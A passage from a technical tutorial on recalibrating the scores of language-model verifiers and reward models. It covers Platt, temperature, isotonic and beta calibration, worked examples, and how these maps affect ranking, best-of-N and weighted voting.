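With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ this returns $q$, so the fit can leave the scores unchanged if a verifier needs no correction. On its own fitting data, it therefore can't do worse than the raw scores in log loss, apart from the small effect of smoothed targets. In the odds form, $b$ multiplies all the odds by the same factor, and $a$ stretches or compresses them. A slope $a$ below 1 corrects overconfidence, and a slope above 1 corrects underconfidence.

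Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds, so they have to be clipped to something like 0.001 and 0.999 first. If many scores are 0 or 1, as happens when a model states its confidence in round percentages, the clipping point affects the fit and should be chosen deliberately.

### Temperature scaling

Take a verifier with one logit for "good" and one for "bad". The softmax function turns a list of logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides both logits by a positive number $T$ first:

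$$p_{\text{good}} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{good}}/T}}{e^{\ell_{\text{good}}/T}+e^{\ell_{\text{bad}}/T}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{good}}-\ell_{\text{bad}}}{T}\right).$$

With two logits, temperature scaling depends only on their difference, so it is Platt scaling of that difference with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the method standard for neural networks, and work on PRMs still uses it as a baseline.

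Sigmoids with only one free parameter predate Platt scaling. Platt recounts that Hastie and Tibshirani fitted normal distributions with a shared variance to SVM scores, then forced the probability to be 0.5 at a score of zero. He objected that one parameter may not be enough to match the true probabilities, an objection that applies equally to temperature scaling.

For a verifier that answers with YES and NO tokens, dividing the whole vocabulary's logits by $T$ and then renormalizing over the two tokens gives the same result as dividing their log-odds by $T$, because all other tokens cancel. If the score adds up the probabilities of several spellings of YES, dividing the logits before the sum and dividing the log-odds after it give different probabilities, so a temperature fitted for one doesn't suit the other. Both temperatures are separate from the one used to sample text from the model,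 although the arithmetic is the same.

Fitting $T$ is a one-dimensional search, and the log loss is convex in $1/T$. At a minimum with finite $T$, the fit satisfies $\sum_i s_i(p_i - t_i) = 0$. Platt scaling also makes the average prediction equal the average outcome, because it sets the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero. Temperature scaling has no $b$, so a temperature-scaled verifier can be too optimistic on average even on the data used to fit it.

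### Both maps on the same data

Suppose a verifier scores 200 held-out answers. It gives 0.95 to 100 of them, of which 60 are correct, and 0.20 to the other 100, of which 10 are correct. The log-odds of the two scores are 2.94 and −1.39.

Platt scaling has two parameters for two groups, so with plain labels it can match both frequencies. The log-odds of 0.6 and 0.1 are 0.41 and −2.20, which gives two equations:

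$$2.94\,a + b = 0.41, \qquad -1.39\,a + b = -2.20.$$

Subtracting them gives $a = 0.60$, and then $b = -1.36$. The smoothed targets move the resulting probabilities only slightly, to 0.595 and 0.105.

Temperature scaling has to satisfy

$$2.94\,\big[\sigma(2.94/T) - 0.6\big] - 1.39\,\big[\sigma(-1.39/T) - 0.1\big] = 0,$$

whose solution is $T \approx 2.91$.

| | Answers scored 0.95 | Answers scored 0.20 | Average | ECE | Log loss |
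|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction correct | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | – | – |
| Raw score | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.225 | 0.80 |
| Temperature, T = 2.91 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Platt, a = 0.60, b = −1.36 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.50 |

This verifier's scores are too high for both groups. Temperature scaling can only move the two scores towards 0.5 or away from it together, so lowering the 0.95 raises the 0.20. The fitted temperature increases the error on the low scores and reduces it on the high scores, where the log loss was severe, but ECE barely improves. The negative intercept in Platt scaling lowers both scores.

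The zero ECE in the last row comes from fitting two parameters to two groups and testing on the same answers. With a continuous range of scores and fresh data, some error would remain.

### Preference pairs leave no room for an intercept

For a preference reward model, the natural input to the map is the difference between two scores, $\Delta = r_A - r_B$. Swapping the answers changes the sign of $\Delta$. Since one of the two answers has to be preferred, the two probabilities must add up to 1:

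$$\sigma(a\Delta + b) + \sigma(-a\Delta + b) = 1.$$

Because $1 - \sigma(z) = \sigma(-z)$, this is the same as $\sigma(a\Delta+b) = \sigma(a\Delta-b)$, which holds only if $b = 0$. Setting $T = 1/a$ then gives $\sigma(\Delta/T)$. So for reward models that score each answer on its own, Platt scaling reduces to temperature scaling, and the single fitted parameter $T$ corrects the scale of the gaps.

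The data must have this symmetry too. If an engineer fits both parameters to 1,000 pairs that all list the preferred answer first, every label is positive, and the best fit is $a = 0$ with a probability of 0.999 for whichever answer comes first. Entering every pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* did when measuring ECE, fixes this. The loss is then the same at $(a, b)$ and $(a, -b)$, and a strictly convex loss has only one minimum, so the minimum is at $b = 0$. Dropping the intercept from the start gives the same answer with less work.

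An intercept is useful when a language model compares two answers in one prompt, because such judges may favour the answer in a particular position. Let $s$ be the judge's log-odds that the first answer is better. Suppose that $s = d + \beta$, where $d$ depends on the answers and changes sign when they swap places, and $\beta$ is a constant bonus for coming first. If the judge's log-odds are 1.2 with A first and −0.4 with B first, then $d = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.4$. The raw probabilities that each answer wins when it comes first are 0.77 for A and 0.40 for B, which add up to 1.17. Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -0.4$ changes them to 0.69 and 0.31, which add up to 1.

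In general, the intercept that cancels the bonus is $b = -a\beta$. This assumes that the bonus is the same for every pair, which probably isn't true, since position is likely to matter more when the answers are close. Running the judge in both orders and taking half the difference of the two log-odds gives $d$ for each pair without that assumption. This takes twice as many judge runs, but temperature scaling is then enough.

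### Temperature can't cross one half

Correctness has no such symmetry. A verifier can score every answer too high, and temperature scaling has no intercept to correct this. If the logit $s$ is positive, so is $s/T$, however large $T$ becomes, so a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5. Suppose 24% of answers are correct and the verifier scores them all above 0.5. After temperature scaling, the average score still exceeds 0.5, which is more than 26 percentage points too high. ECE is at least the gap between the average score and the success rate, so it also stays above 0.26.

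In the same situation, the fitted $T$ tends to land at the upper end of its search range. At $1/T = 0$, where every prediction is 0.5, the slope of the log loss with respect to $1/T$ is $-\sum_i s_i(y_i - \tfrac12)$. If most of the confident answers are wrong, this slope is positive, so only a negative temperature would reduce the loss further, and that would reverse the ranking. The best permitted temperature is therefore infinite, which gives everything a score of 0.5. A fitted temperature at the edge of the search range is a sign that the map needs an intercept.

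With three classes, such as the correct, neutral and incorrect labels of some PRMs, temperature scaling can't change the order of the classes or lower the top class's probability below 1/3.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proved the limit for two classes and measured how often it matters. Eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Shen used these ratings as the scores, rather than verifier outputs. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are common misconceptions. For each model and task, Shen fitted the maps on 200 questions and tested them on another 1,271 from ARC or 617 from TruthfulQA.

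The stated confidence hardly depended on the model or the task. Its median lay between 0.80 and 1.00 in all 22 combinations, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy came closer to a level of confidence that all the models expressed anyway. A selection of the results:

| Model and task | Accuracy | ECE, raw | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | Temperature's lower limit |
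|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.245 |
| Gemma3-1B, TruthfulQA | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.278 | 0.088 | 0.263 |
| Llama3.2-1B, TruthfulQA | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.254 | 0.073 | 0.252 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.101 | 0.116 | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ARC | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 | none |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | none |

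In eight of the 22 combinations, the fitted temperature reached 100, the highest value Shen allowed. All eight had an accuracy below 50%. Five ended within one percentage point of the theoretical limit, and the other three ended between 1.5 and 3 points above it. The cap on $T$ may explain the excess, because if a stated confidence of 100% is entered as 0.999999, dividing its log-odds by 100 still leaves a probability of 0.53.

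Platt scaling had the lower ECE in 15 combinations and temperature scaling in six, with one tie. Temperature scaling's largest advantage was 0.019, whereas Platt scaling's was 0.232, for Gemma3-1B on ARC. Platt scaling did better even though the comparison favored temperature scaling, since Shen chose $T$ to minimize ECE directly but fitted the Platt maps by logistic regression. When accuracy is well above one half, as for Qwen2.5-3B on ARC, the intercept adds little.

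The last row of the table shows that Qwen2.5-14B was already close to calibrated on ARC, and both maps made its calibration slightly worse. With 200 questions, sampling error alone moves the measured accuracy of a model that is right 92% of the time by about two points.

The fitted temperature for each model also varied greatly between tasks, so an engineer couldn't reuse one value across them. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.97 on ARC, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. For Gemma3-4B, it was 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA.

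### What the low error of Gemma3-1B is worth

Platt scaling achieved an ECE of 0.030 for a model that is right a quarter of the time, even though the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on ARC (AUROC 0.516). When scores carry no information, the best-fitting slope is close to zero and the best intercept is the log-odds of the base rate, here about −1.07. The recalibrated confidence is then roughly 25% for every answer. Like scorer C, which gave every answer the base rate, it is well calibrated but doesn't help a user choose between answers, though it does warn them not to rely on the model.

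The Brier score separates the two qualities if it is split into three parts, a decomposition due to Murphy:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error, resolution measures how far the success rate at each score is from the overall success rate $\pi$, and uncertainty is $\pi(1-\pi)$. A strictly increasing map changes reliability, but it can't increase resolution because answers that shared a score before still share one afterwards.

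*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) computes these parts for several scorers of a 2-billion-parameter model's answers, almost all to reading-comprehension questions. One scorer was an outcome verifier in the sense used here, a linear classifier that uses the model's internal state after the answer to predict whether the answer is correct. Another was the model's own stated confidence. The stated confidence had a much better ECE than the classifier (0.07 against 0.22) but much worse resolution (0.012 against 0.064), and it took only 8 distinct values over 10,705 answers.

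The stated confidence and the classifier had similar Brier scores, 0.15 and 0.16. A map that removed all of the reliability error would lower the classifier's score to about 0.09 but leave the stated confidence above 0.14. The classifier is therefore the better one to recalibrate, even though its ECE is worse. A two-parameter map can remove all of the error only if the true curve is close to a sigmoid.

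### A verifier for chemistry

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), Polat, Kurban and colleagues tested Platt scaling on a verifier without a neural network. The verifier is a program that extracts claims, such as molecular formulas, from a language model's answer and checks them against databases and physical laws. Its score is the fraction of checked claims that pass. This score needs recalibration because it isn't the probability that the answer's main claim is right. The program may have failed to extract that claim, or checked several that don't matter.

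On 484 held-out items, of which 81% were correct, the raw score was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.111. Platt scaling fitted on the other half of the data lowered the ECE to 0.060 and the Brier score from 0.121 to 0.111. Isotonic regression, a step function that gives many scores the same value, lowered the ECE only to 0.088. Each answer has few checkable claims, so the score takes few distinct values, and on 484 items the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance. Platt scaling's improvement over the raw score is more convincing because the Brier score, which doesn't depend on bins, also fell.

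Polat and colleagues put the raw fraction, rather than its logit, into the sigmoid. This is reasonable here because an answer whose claims all pass has a score of exactly 1, and its logit would be infinite. Temperature scaling in its usual form would be a poor choice because the infinite logit would keep those answers at a probability of 1 whatever the temperature.

### A coefficient that nobody fitted

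Copying a map from elsewhere is tempting when labels are scarce, and it can make the scores worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had GPT-5.1 search the web and estimate the probabilities of future events. These are again a model's own probabilities, with no separate verifier. As one of several baselines, they applied

$$p = \sigma\big(\sqrt{3}\,\text{logit}\,q\big)$$

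to every forecast $q$. The coefficient followed the convention of an earlier report on forecasting with language models, which had found that the models hedge towards 0.5. Yuan and colleagues call the baseline Platt scaling, but it has no intercept, so it is temperature scaling with $T = 1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$. And no part of it was fitted to GPT-5.1's forecasts.

The map turns 0.6 into 0.67 and 0.9 into 0.98. On 1,587 questions, with the prediction-market and dataset groups weighted equally, it raised the Brier score by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The forecasts were evidently less underconfident than the coefficient implied. If events forecast at 0.9 really happen 90% of the time, moving them to 0.98 adds about 0.006 to their expected Brier score.

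The map also made the forecasts less consistent with each other. Yuan and colleagues asked for the probability of each event and, separately, of its opposite, and measured how far the two were from adding up to 1. The map increased the average squared gap by 61%. The symmetry that rules out an intercept for preference pairs partly explains this increase. A map with $b = 0$ preserves a sum of 1 but doesn't correct other sums, and a coefficient above 1 can widen the gap. For example, if the forecasts for an event and its opposite are both 0.6, their sum exceeds 1 by 0.2 before the map and by 0.34 after it.

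Fitting the coefficient would probably have avoided the loss in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues trained their own method on questions with known outcomes, and a fit on those questions could have given a coefficient of 1 or less if the forecasts didn't need sharpening. The poor result is evidence against borrowing $\sqrt3$, but it doesn't show how well Platt scaling with a fitted coefficient would have done on these forecasts.

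## Isotonic regression, binning and the ranking of outputs

Platt scaling works well only if the success rate rises with the score roughly as a sigmoid. Histogram binning and isotonic regression don't assume this shape and estimate the curve from held-out data, so they need more data. They can also change how outputs rank, which Platt scaling with a positive slope can't do.

### Histogram binning

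In *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) wanted to decide which past donors a charity should write to. Each letter cost money, so it was worth sending only if the probability of a donation times the expected gift was more than the $0.68 it cost to send. A good ranking of donors wasn't enough, because the expected gift differed from person to person.

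One of Zadrozny and Elkan's classifiers was naive Bayes, which treats every attribute of a person as independent evidence. Attributes usually overlap, so the classifier counts the same evidence several times and its scores end up too close to 0 or 1, although they tend to rank people well. Zadrozny and Elkan sorted the examples by score and cut them into ten bins of equal size. They then estimated each new person's probability of donating as the fraction of donors in the bin that matched the person's score.

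They used the classifier's own training data for the bins, but recommended held-out data for most other learning methods.

Using fewer bins makes the estimated success rate in each bin more precise, but it assigns the same probability to answers with quite different scores. With 200 held-out answers split evenly into ten bins, each bin holds 20 answers, and an estimated success rate of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.11.

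Eight scored answers are enough to show both problems, and also how isotonic regression deals with them:

| Score | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label (1 = correct) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two bins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Four bins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

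Using two bins gives the answers scored 0.82 and 0.97 the same recalibrated score, while using four ranks the 0.97 answer below the 0.82 one, almost certainly because of chance.

### Isotonic regression by hand

In 2002, Zadrozny and Elkan proposed calibrating with isotonic regression, which chooses the non-decreasing function $g$ that minimizes $\sum_i (g(s_i)-y_i)^2$ on the held-out data. Users don't have to choose the number of bins, because the data determine where the steps in $g$ fall.

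The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this function exactly. It starts with each label as its own block and moves from the lowest score to the highest. Whenever a block has a lower average than the block before it, the algorithm merges the two and then compares the merged block with the one before that. On the eight answers it runs as follows:

1. The labels at 0.55 and 0.60 are 0 and 1, which is already in order.
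2. The label at 0.70 is 0, which is below 1. Merging it with the answer at 0.60 gives an average of 1/2.
3. The label at 0.75 is 0, which is below 1/2. Merging gives a block of three answers with an average of 1/3. The block before it has an average of 0, so the order is fine.
4. The labels at 0.82 and 0.88 are both 1, and nothing needs merging.
5. The label at 0.93 is 0. Merging it with the answer at 0.88 gives 1/2, which is below the 1 at 0.82, so that answer joins too. The block of three has an average of 2/3.
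6. The label at 0.97 is 1, which is above 2/3, and the algorithm stops.

The Brier score on these eight answers falls from 0.30 to 0.17. For a new score between two blocks, such as 0.79, an engineer can use either block's fitted value or interpolate between the two.

The same step function can be derived from the ROC curve, which plots the fraction of correct answers above each cut-off against the fraction of wrong answers above it. The area under this curve is the AUROC. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, showed that pool-adjacent-violators calibration is equivalent to taking the curve's upper convex hull. The slope of each hull segment is a likelihood ratio. In the example, the middle segments have slopes of 2 and 1/2. Since half the answers are correct, these slopes are also the odds of being correct, which gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

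The fitted function is least reliable at its ends. Every future answer that scores 0.97 or more gets a probability of 1 on the evidence of a single answer, and the first wrong one would make the log loss infinite. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (2015) describes Venn–Abers prediction, which exposes this weakness by adding the new answer to the held-out data and running isotonic regression twice, once with the answer labelled wrong and once with it labelled correct. For a new answer scored 0.98, the two fits give probabilities of 0.6 and 1. With hundreds of held-out answers near that score, the two probabilities would be nearly equal.

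*Getting More Out of Small Data Sets* warns that isotonic regression also relies on the scorer to rank well. If the highest scores belong to worse answers, perhaps because a reward model gives high scores to long, confident nonsense, isotonic regression flattens the drop in quality instead of reproducing it. In *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models*, Naeini and Cooper (2017) relax the requirement that the fitted function never decrease. Their method uses near-isotonic regression, which penalizes decreases but allows them if the data support them strongly enough.

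### Beta calibration

Beta calibration is a smooth map with three parameters, so it is more flexible than Platt scaling but much less so than isotonic regression. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, derived it for scores $s$ between 0 and 1. They assumed that the scores of each class follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on that range, instead of the normal distributions behind Platt scaling. The ratio of two beta densities gives the map

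$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{c}\,\frac{s^{a}}{(1-s)^{b}}.$$

With $a = b$, this is Platt scaling applied to the log-odds of $s$. Allowing $a$ and $b$ to differ lets the two ends of the scale be adjusted separately. Near $s = 0$ the denominator is close to 1, so $a$ controls the low scores, while $b$ controls the high ones.

Suppose a verifier's low scores are about right but its high scores are inflated. Setting $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0$ turns 0.1 into 0.10, 0.5 into 0.41, 0.9 into 0.74 and 0.99 into 0.91. Platt scaling on log-odds uses the same slope for low and high scores, so compressing the high scores this much would also compress the low ones.

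Fitting the map takes no special software. Taking logarithms gives

$$\text{logit}\,p = a\ln s - b\ln(1-s) + c,$$

which is ordinary logistic regression with the two inputs $\ln s$ and $-\ln(1-s)$. The fit can return a negative $a$ or $b$, and the map then falls over part of the range. This never happened in Kull and colleagues' experiments. If it does, they suggest setting the negative coefficient to zero and fitting the rest again.

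Those experiments covered 41 datasets, with naive Bayes and two versions of AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers. One version of AdaBoost pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. On that version's outputs, beta calibration had an average rank of 1.27 out of four by log loss, ahead of Platt scaling (2.41), isotonic regression (3.12) and the raw scores (3.20). On a dataset of satellite images, Platt scaling raised the log loss from 0.041 to 0.053, while beta calibration lowered it to 0.040.

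The comparison is somewhat unfair to Platt scaling, because Kull and colleagues fed the sigmoid probabilities instead of log-odds. They also tested beta calibration with $a = b$, which is Platt scaling on log-odds. It had the second-best log loss, after full beta calibration, for both this AdaBoost and naive Bayes. So the advantage comes partly from using log-odds and partly from the third parameter.

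Beta calibration was significantly ahead of isotonic regression by log loss, but not by Brier score. Kull and colleagues suggest that beta calibration does better on log loss because it minimizes log loss directly. That can't be the whole explanation, since the isotonic step function also has the lowest log loss of any non-decreasing function on the data used to fit it. It seems more likely that isotonic regression overfits at the ends, where its steps often reach 0 and 1, and many of the datasets had only a few hundred examples. Isotonic regression was marginally the best method on one dataset with 35,000 examples.

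### Which errors each map can correct

A reliability diagram of the raw scores shows which recalibration map is needed. Scores that are too close to 0.5 give an S-shaped curve, and scores that are too extreme give an inverse-S curve. The two halves of the curve can differ. Flach's *The Why and How of Classifier Calibration* includes the case of a classifier that is overconfident about one class and underconfident about the other.

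| Map | Errors it can correct | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | All log-odds too large or too small by one factor | None |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | The same, plus a constant shift in log-odds | None if the slope is positive |
| Beta calibration | The same, with different distortion at the two ends | None if a and b are positive |
| Isotonic regression | Any non-decreasing curve | Creates ties |
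| Histogram binning | Any curve, but only as finely as the bins | Creates ties and can reverse the order |

Park and colleagues tried temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning on process reward models (PRMs). These simple methods often helped when the policy was a weak model such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose success the PRM overestimated almost everywhere. They typically failed on AIME problems when they had been calibrated on MATH problems.

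Isotonic regression and binning can lower high scores and raise low ones, so Park and colleagues' explanation that such methods shift or rescale all predictions uniformly is too strong for these two. But if a score of 0.8 corresponds to a 60% chance of success on a MATH problem and 10% on an AIME problem, no function of the score alone can give the correct probability for both.

### An increasing map can't change the ranking

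Let $g$ be strictly increasing, so $s_i > s_j$ implies $g(s_i) > g(s_j)$. Equal scores also stay equal, so applying $g$ does not change the result of any comparison between two scores.

AUROC depends on nothing but such comparisons. With $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong answers,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big),$$

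where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Replacing every $s$ by $g(s)$ changes none of the terms. Pairwise accuracy is the same sum restricted to chosen pairs, so it doesn't change either. In best-of-N, answer $k$ wins if $s_k \ge s_j$ for every other answer $j$, and then $g(s_k) \ge g(s_j)$ as well, so the same answer wins.

Shen proves the corresponding result for systems that answer only above a confidence threshold. The answers that score above any threshold $t$ before recalibration are the same ones that score above $g(t)$ after it. Recalibration therefore only makes it easier to choose a threshold, and can't improve the available trade-offs between how many questions a system answers and how often it is wrong.

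Fitting Platt scaling therefore can't harm or improve best-of-N. If a paper reports that a strictly increasing map improved best-of-N, something else must have changed.

The proof holds only if every score being compared goes through the same map. Using one temperature for short answers and another for long ones can change how the answers rank. So can any map that takes inputs besides the score, such as the method of Qiao and colleagues, which weights several PRMs differently for each partial solution.

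### How a fitted map can still change it

If the slope $a$ is negative, Platt scaling reverses the ranking, AUROC becomes one minus its old value, and best-of-N selects the answer with the lowest raw score. This can happen by chance with a weak scorer. For example, if a scorer's true AUROC is 0.52 and the held-out set has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. It therefore falls below 0.5 about three times in ten, and the fitted slope is usually negative in those cases. All of Shen's 22 fitted slopes were positive, although several of the AUROCs on the test questions were below 0.5. Restricting $a$ to positive values is a sensible precaution, unless there is strong evidence that the scorer tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

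Isotonic regression gives every answer in a block the same probability, and a block can span a wide range of scores. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. If best-of-N breaks ties at random, an answer originally scored 0.82 is as likely to be selected as one scored 0.93 in the same block.

Ties can seem to improve the ranking. In the eight-answer example, AUROC rises from 0.69 to 0.81 after isotonic regression, because the algorithm merges exactly the stretches where the raw order was wrong. Isotonic regression can't lower AUROC on the fitting data, since the convex hull of the ROC curve never lies below the curve itself. But on new answers the wrong orderings will be in other places, and ties discard any information the raw scores had about the order of the tied answers. Using the raw score to break ties restores the original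 best-of-N choice.

Suppose two neighbouring bins have true success rates of 0.70 and 0.75, and each holds 20 answers. The observed rates are in the wrong order about 30% of the time, and then every answer in the lower bin ranks above every answer in the upper one. Running the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm on the bin averages removes these reversals. If the upper bin has 13 correct answers out of 20 and the lower one has 15, the algorithm assigns both a rate of 28/40, or 0.70.

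A sigmoid is mathematically strictly increasing, but rounding can give different logits the same probability. In double precision, the result rounds to exactly 1 for logits above about 37. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, this happens above about 6.2, so two excellent answers with logits of 7 and 9 tie. Ranking by logits, and converting to probabilities only for display or thresholds, avoids the problem.

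### Three classes need more care

For a PRM with three classes, the recalibration map acts on three logits at once. Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues (2020), in *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks*, studied maps that preserve the order of each input's logits. They wanted a map that was more flexible than temperature scaling but couldn't lower a classifier's accuracy, even if the map overfitted a small calibration set.

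They proved that every continuous map of this kind can be built the same way. The map sorts the logits, gives the lowest any value, and obtains each higher one by adding a positive amount to the one below, or zero if the original two were tied. It then returns the values to their original positions. A neural network can learn the amounts, and the output will keep the order whatever it learns. If each new logit may depend only on its own old value, the map has to apply one increasing function to all the logits, as temperature scaling does with a linear function.

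Temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes within a step, but it can change the ranking of answers. Suppose the final step of answer A has logits of 2, 2 and −4 for correct, neutral and incorrect, and that of answer B has 1, 0 and 0. The probability of "correct" is 0.50 for A and 0.58 for B. After temperature scaling with $T = 2$, it is 0.49 for A and 0.45 for B, so A now ranks above B. The proof for increasing maps doesn't apply because the new probability of "correct" depends on all three logits, not just on the old probability. To keep the ranking, an engineer can compute the probability of "correct" first and recalibrate that single number with an increasing map.

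### Votes depend on the size of the scores

In weighted voting, the system samples several solutions, adds up the scores of those that reach the same final answer, and returns the answer with the largest total. Applying a strictly increasing map to the scores can change the winner. Suppose answer A has one sample with a score of 0.9 and answer B has two with 0.4 each. A wins by 0.9 to 0.8, but if the map sends 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.35, B wins by 0.7 to 0.6.

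Multiplying all scores by the same positive number is the only change certain to preserve the result of every vote. Even subtracting a constant from each score can change the result, because an answer with more samples loses more from its total.

Recalibrating scores with an increasing map can change the result of a weighted vote only if there are at least three samples. If there are two and they disagree, each answer has one vote, and the one with the higher score wins under any increasing map. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) tested voting with two samples per problem from a compressed Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500. Voting weighted by a verifier was right on 72.7% of problems, compared with 70.0% for plain majority voting. That gain comes entirely from the verifier's ranking, so recalibration with an increasing map couldn't have added to it.

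It isn't obvious that B should win in the example just because the recalibrated probabilities favour it. Adding probabilities is a convention. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derived the best weights under simple assumptions: the samples are independent, the policy is right with probability $q$, and each of the $m-1$ wrong answers is equally likely. A sample with score $s$ should then have the weight

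$$w = \log\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} + \log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q},$$

where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are again the densities of the score among correct and wrong solutions. If $p$ is the calibrated probability for a sample on this question, Bayes' rule makes the first term $\text{logit}\,p - \text{logit}\,q$. The terms with $q$ cancel, which leaves

$$w = \text{logit}\,p + \log(m-1).$$

Each sample's vote should therefore be weighted by the log-odds of its calibrated probability $p$, and a sample with $p$ below $1/m$ should count against its own answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) obtains the same log-odds weights for voters of known accuracy when there are two possible answers, and shows that plain majority voting is optimal when all voters are equally accurate.

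In the example, the recalibrated probabilities are 0.6 for A's one sample and 0.35 for each of B's two. With only two possible answers, A's total is 0.41 and B's is −1.24. A wins because both of B's samples are probably wrong and A is the only alternative. With ten possible answers, the totals are 2.60 and 3.16, and B wins because two samples would rarely agree on the same wrong answer by chance. But samples from one model often share a mistake, so the formula probably gives agreement too much weight.

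Kuang and colleagues tested a simplified version, $w = \text{logit}\,s - \text{logit}\,b$, on 35 combinations of five policies and seven PRMs. They chose the single number $b$ on held-out questions to maximize the accuracy of the vote. This matched the accuracy of voting with raw scores using 37.1% of the computation on MATH and 21.3% on MATH500. With 32 samples per problem on MATH, results for five of the PRMs, averaged over the policies, were:

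| PRM | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Vote with raw scores | Vote with shifted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2% | 65.3% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

The weight is a strictly increasing function of the score, so the best-of-N column would be the same with either the weight or the score. The voting results improve by 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points on the same samples and scores.

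Kuang and colleagues call this calibration, but $b$ maximizes accuracy and nothing in the procedure makes the scores match observed frequencies. They also tried estimating the densities and $q$ separately, which is closer to calibration. For three of the five PRMs in the table, that did no better than raw scores, give or take a few tenths of a point. The best weights varied widely between questions, and for most PRMs the estimate of $q$ was off by more than 0.2 on average. So there is good evidence that the scale of the scores matters in a vote, but much weaker evidence that calibrating them with one map for all questions gives the right scale.

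Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, found something similar with a model's confidence in its own solutions. They weight each solution's vote by $e^{c/T}$, where $c$ is the confidence, divided by the total over all samples for the question. A very high $T$ makes the weights equal and gives a majority vote, while a very low $T$ gives best-of-N. They tuned $T$ on 10% of the data. With their best measure of confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its solution being correct, a weighted vote of ten samples was as accurate as a majority vote of 18.6 samples. Without the tuned exponential, it was only as accurate as a majority vote of 14.8.

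Taubenfeld and colleagues found that their best-calibrated measure saved the fewest samples. A yes-or-no verdict from the model had an ECE of 0.005 after temperature scaling and saved 10% of the samples, while the probability had an ECE of 0.030 and saved 46%. They explain that a measure can be perfectly calibrated just by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it gives all samples for the same question equal weight. The savings were predicted by how often a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one to the same question, which no increasing map can change.

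A system that adds up scores from several verifiers has the same problem of scale. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) first converts each verifier's score to a vote of 0 or 1, because the score formats are inconsistent. This discards the order of scores on the same side of the cut-off. A strictly increasing map for each verifier would keep that order and still give a common scale, but fitting every map would require enough labels.

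### Products of step scores

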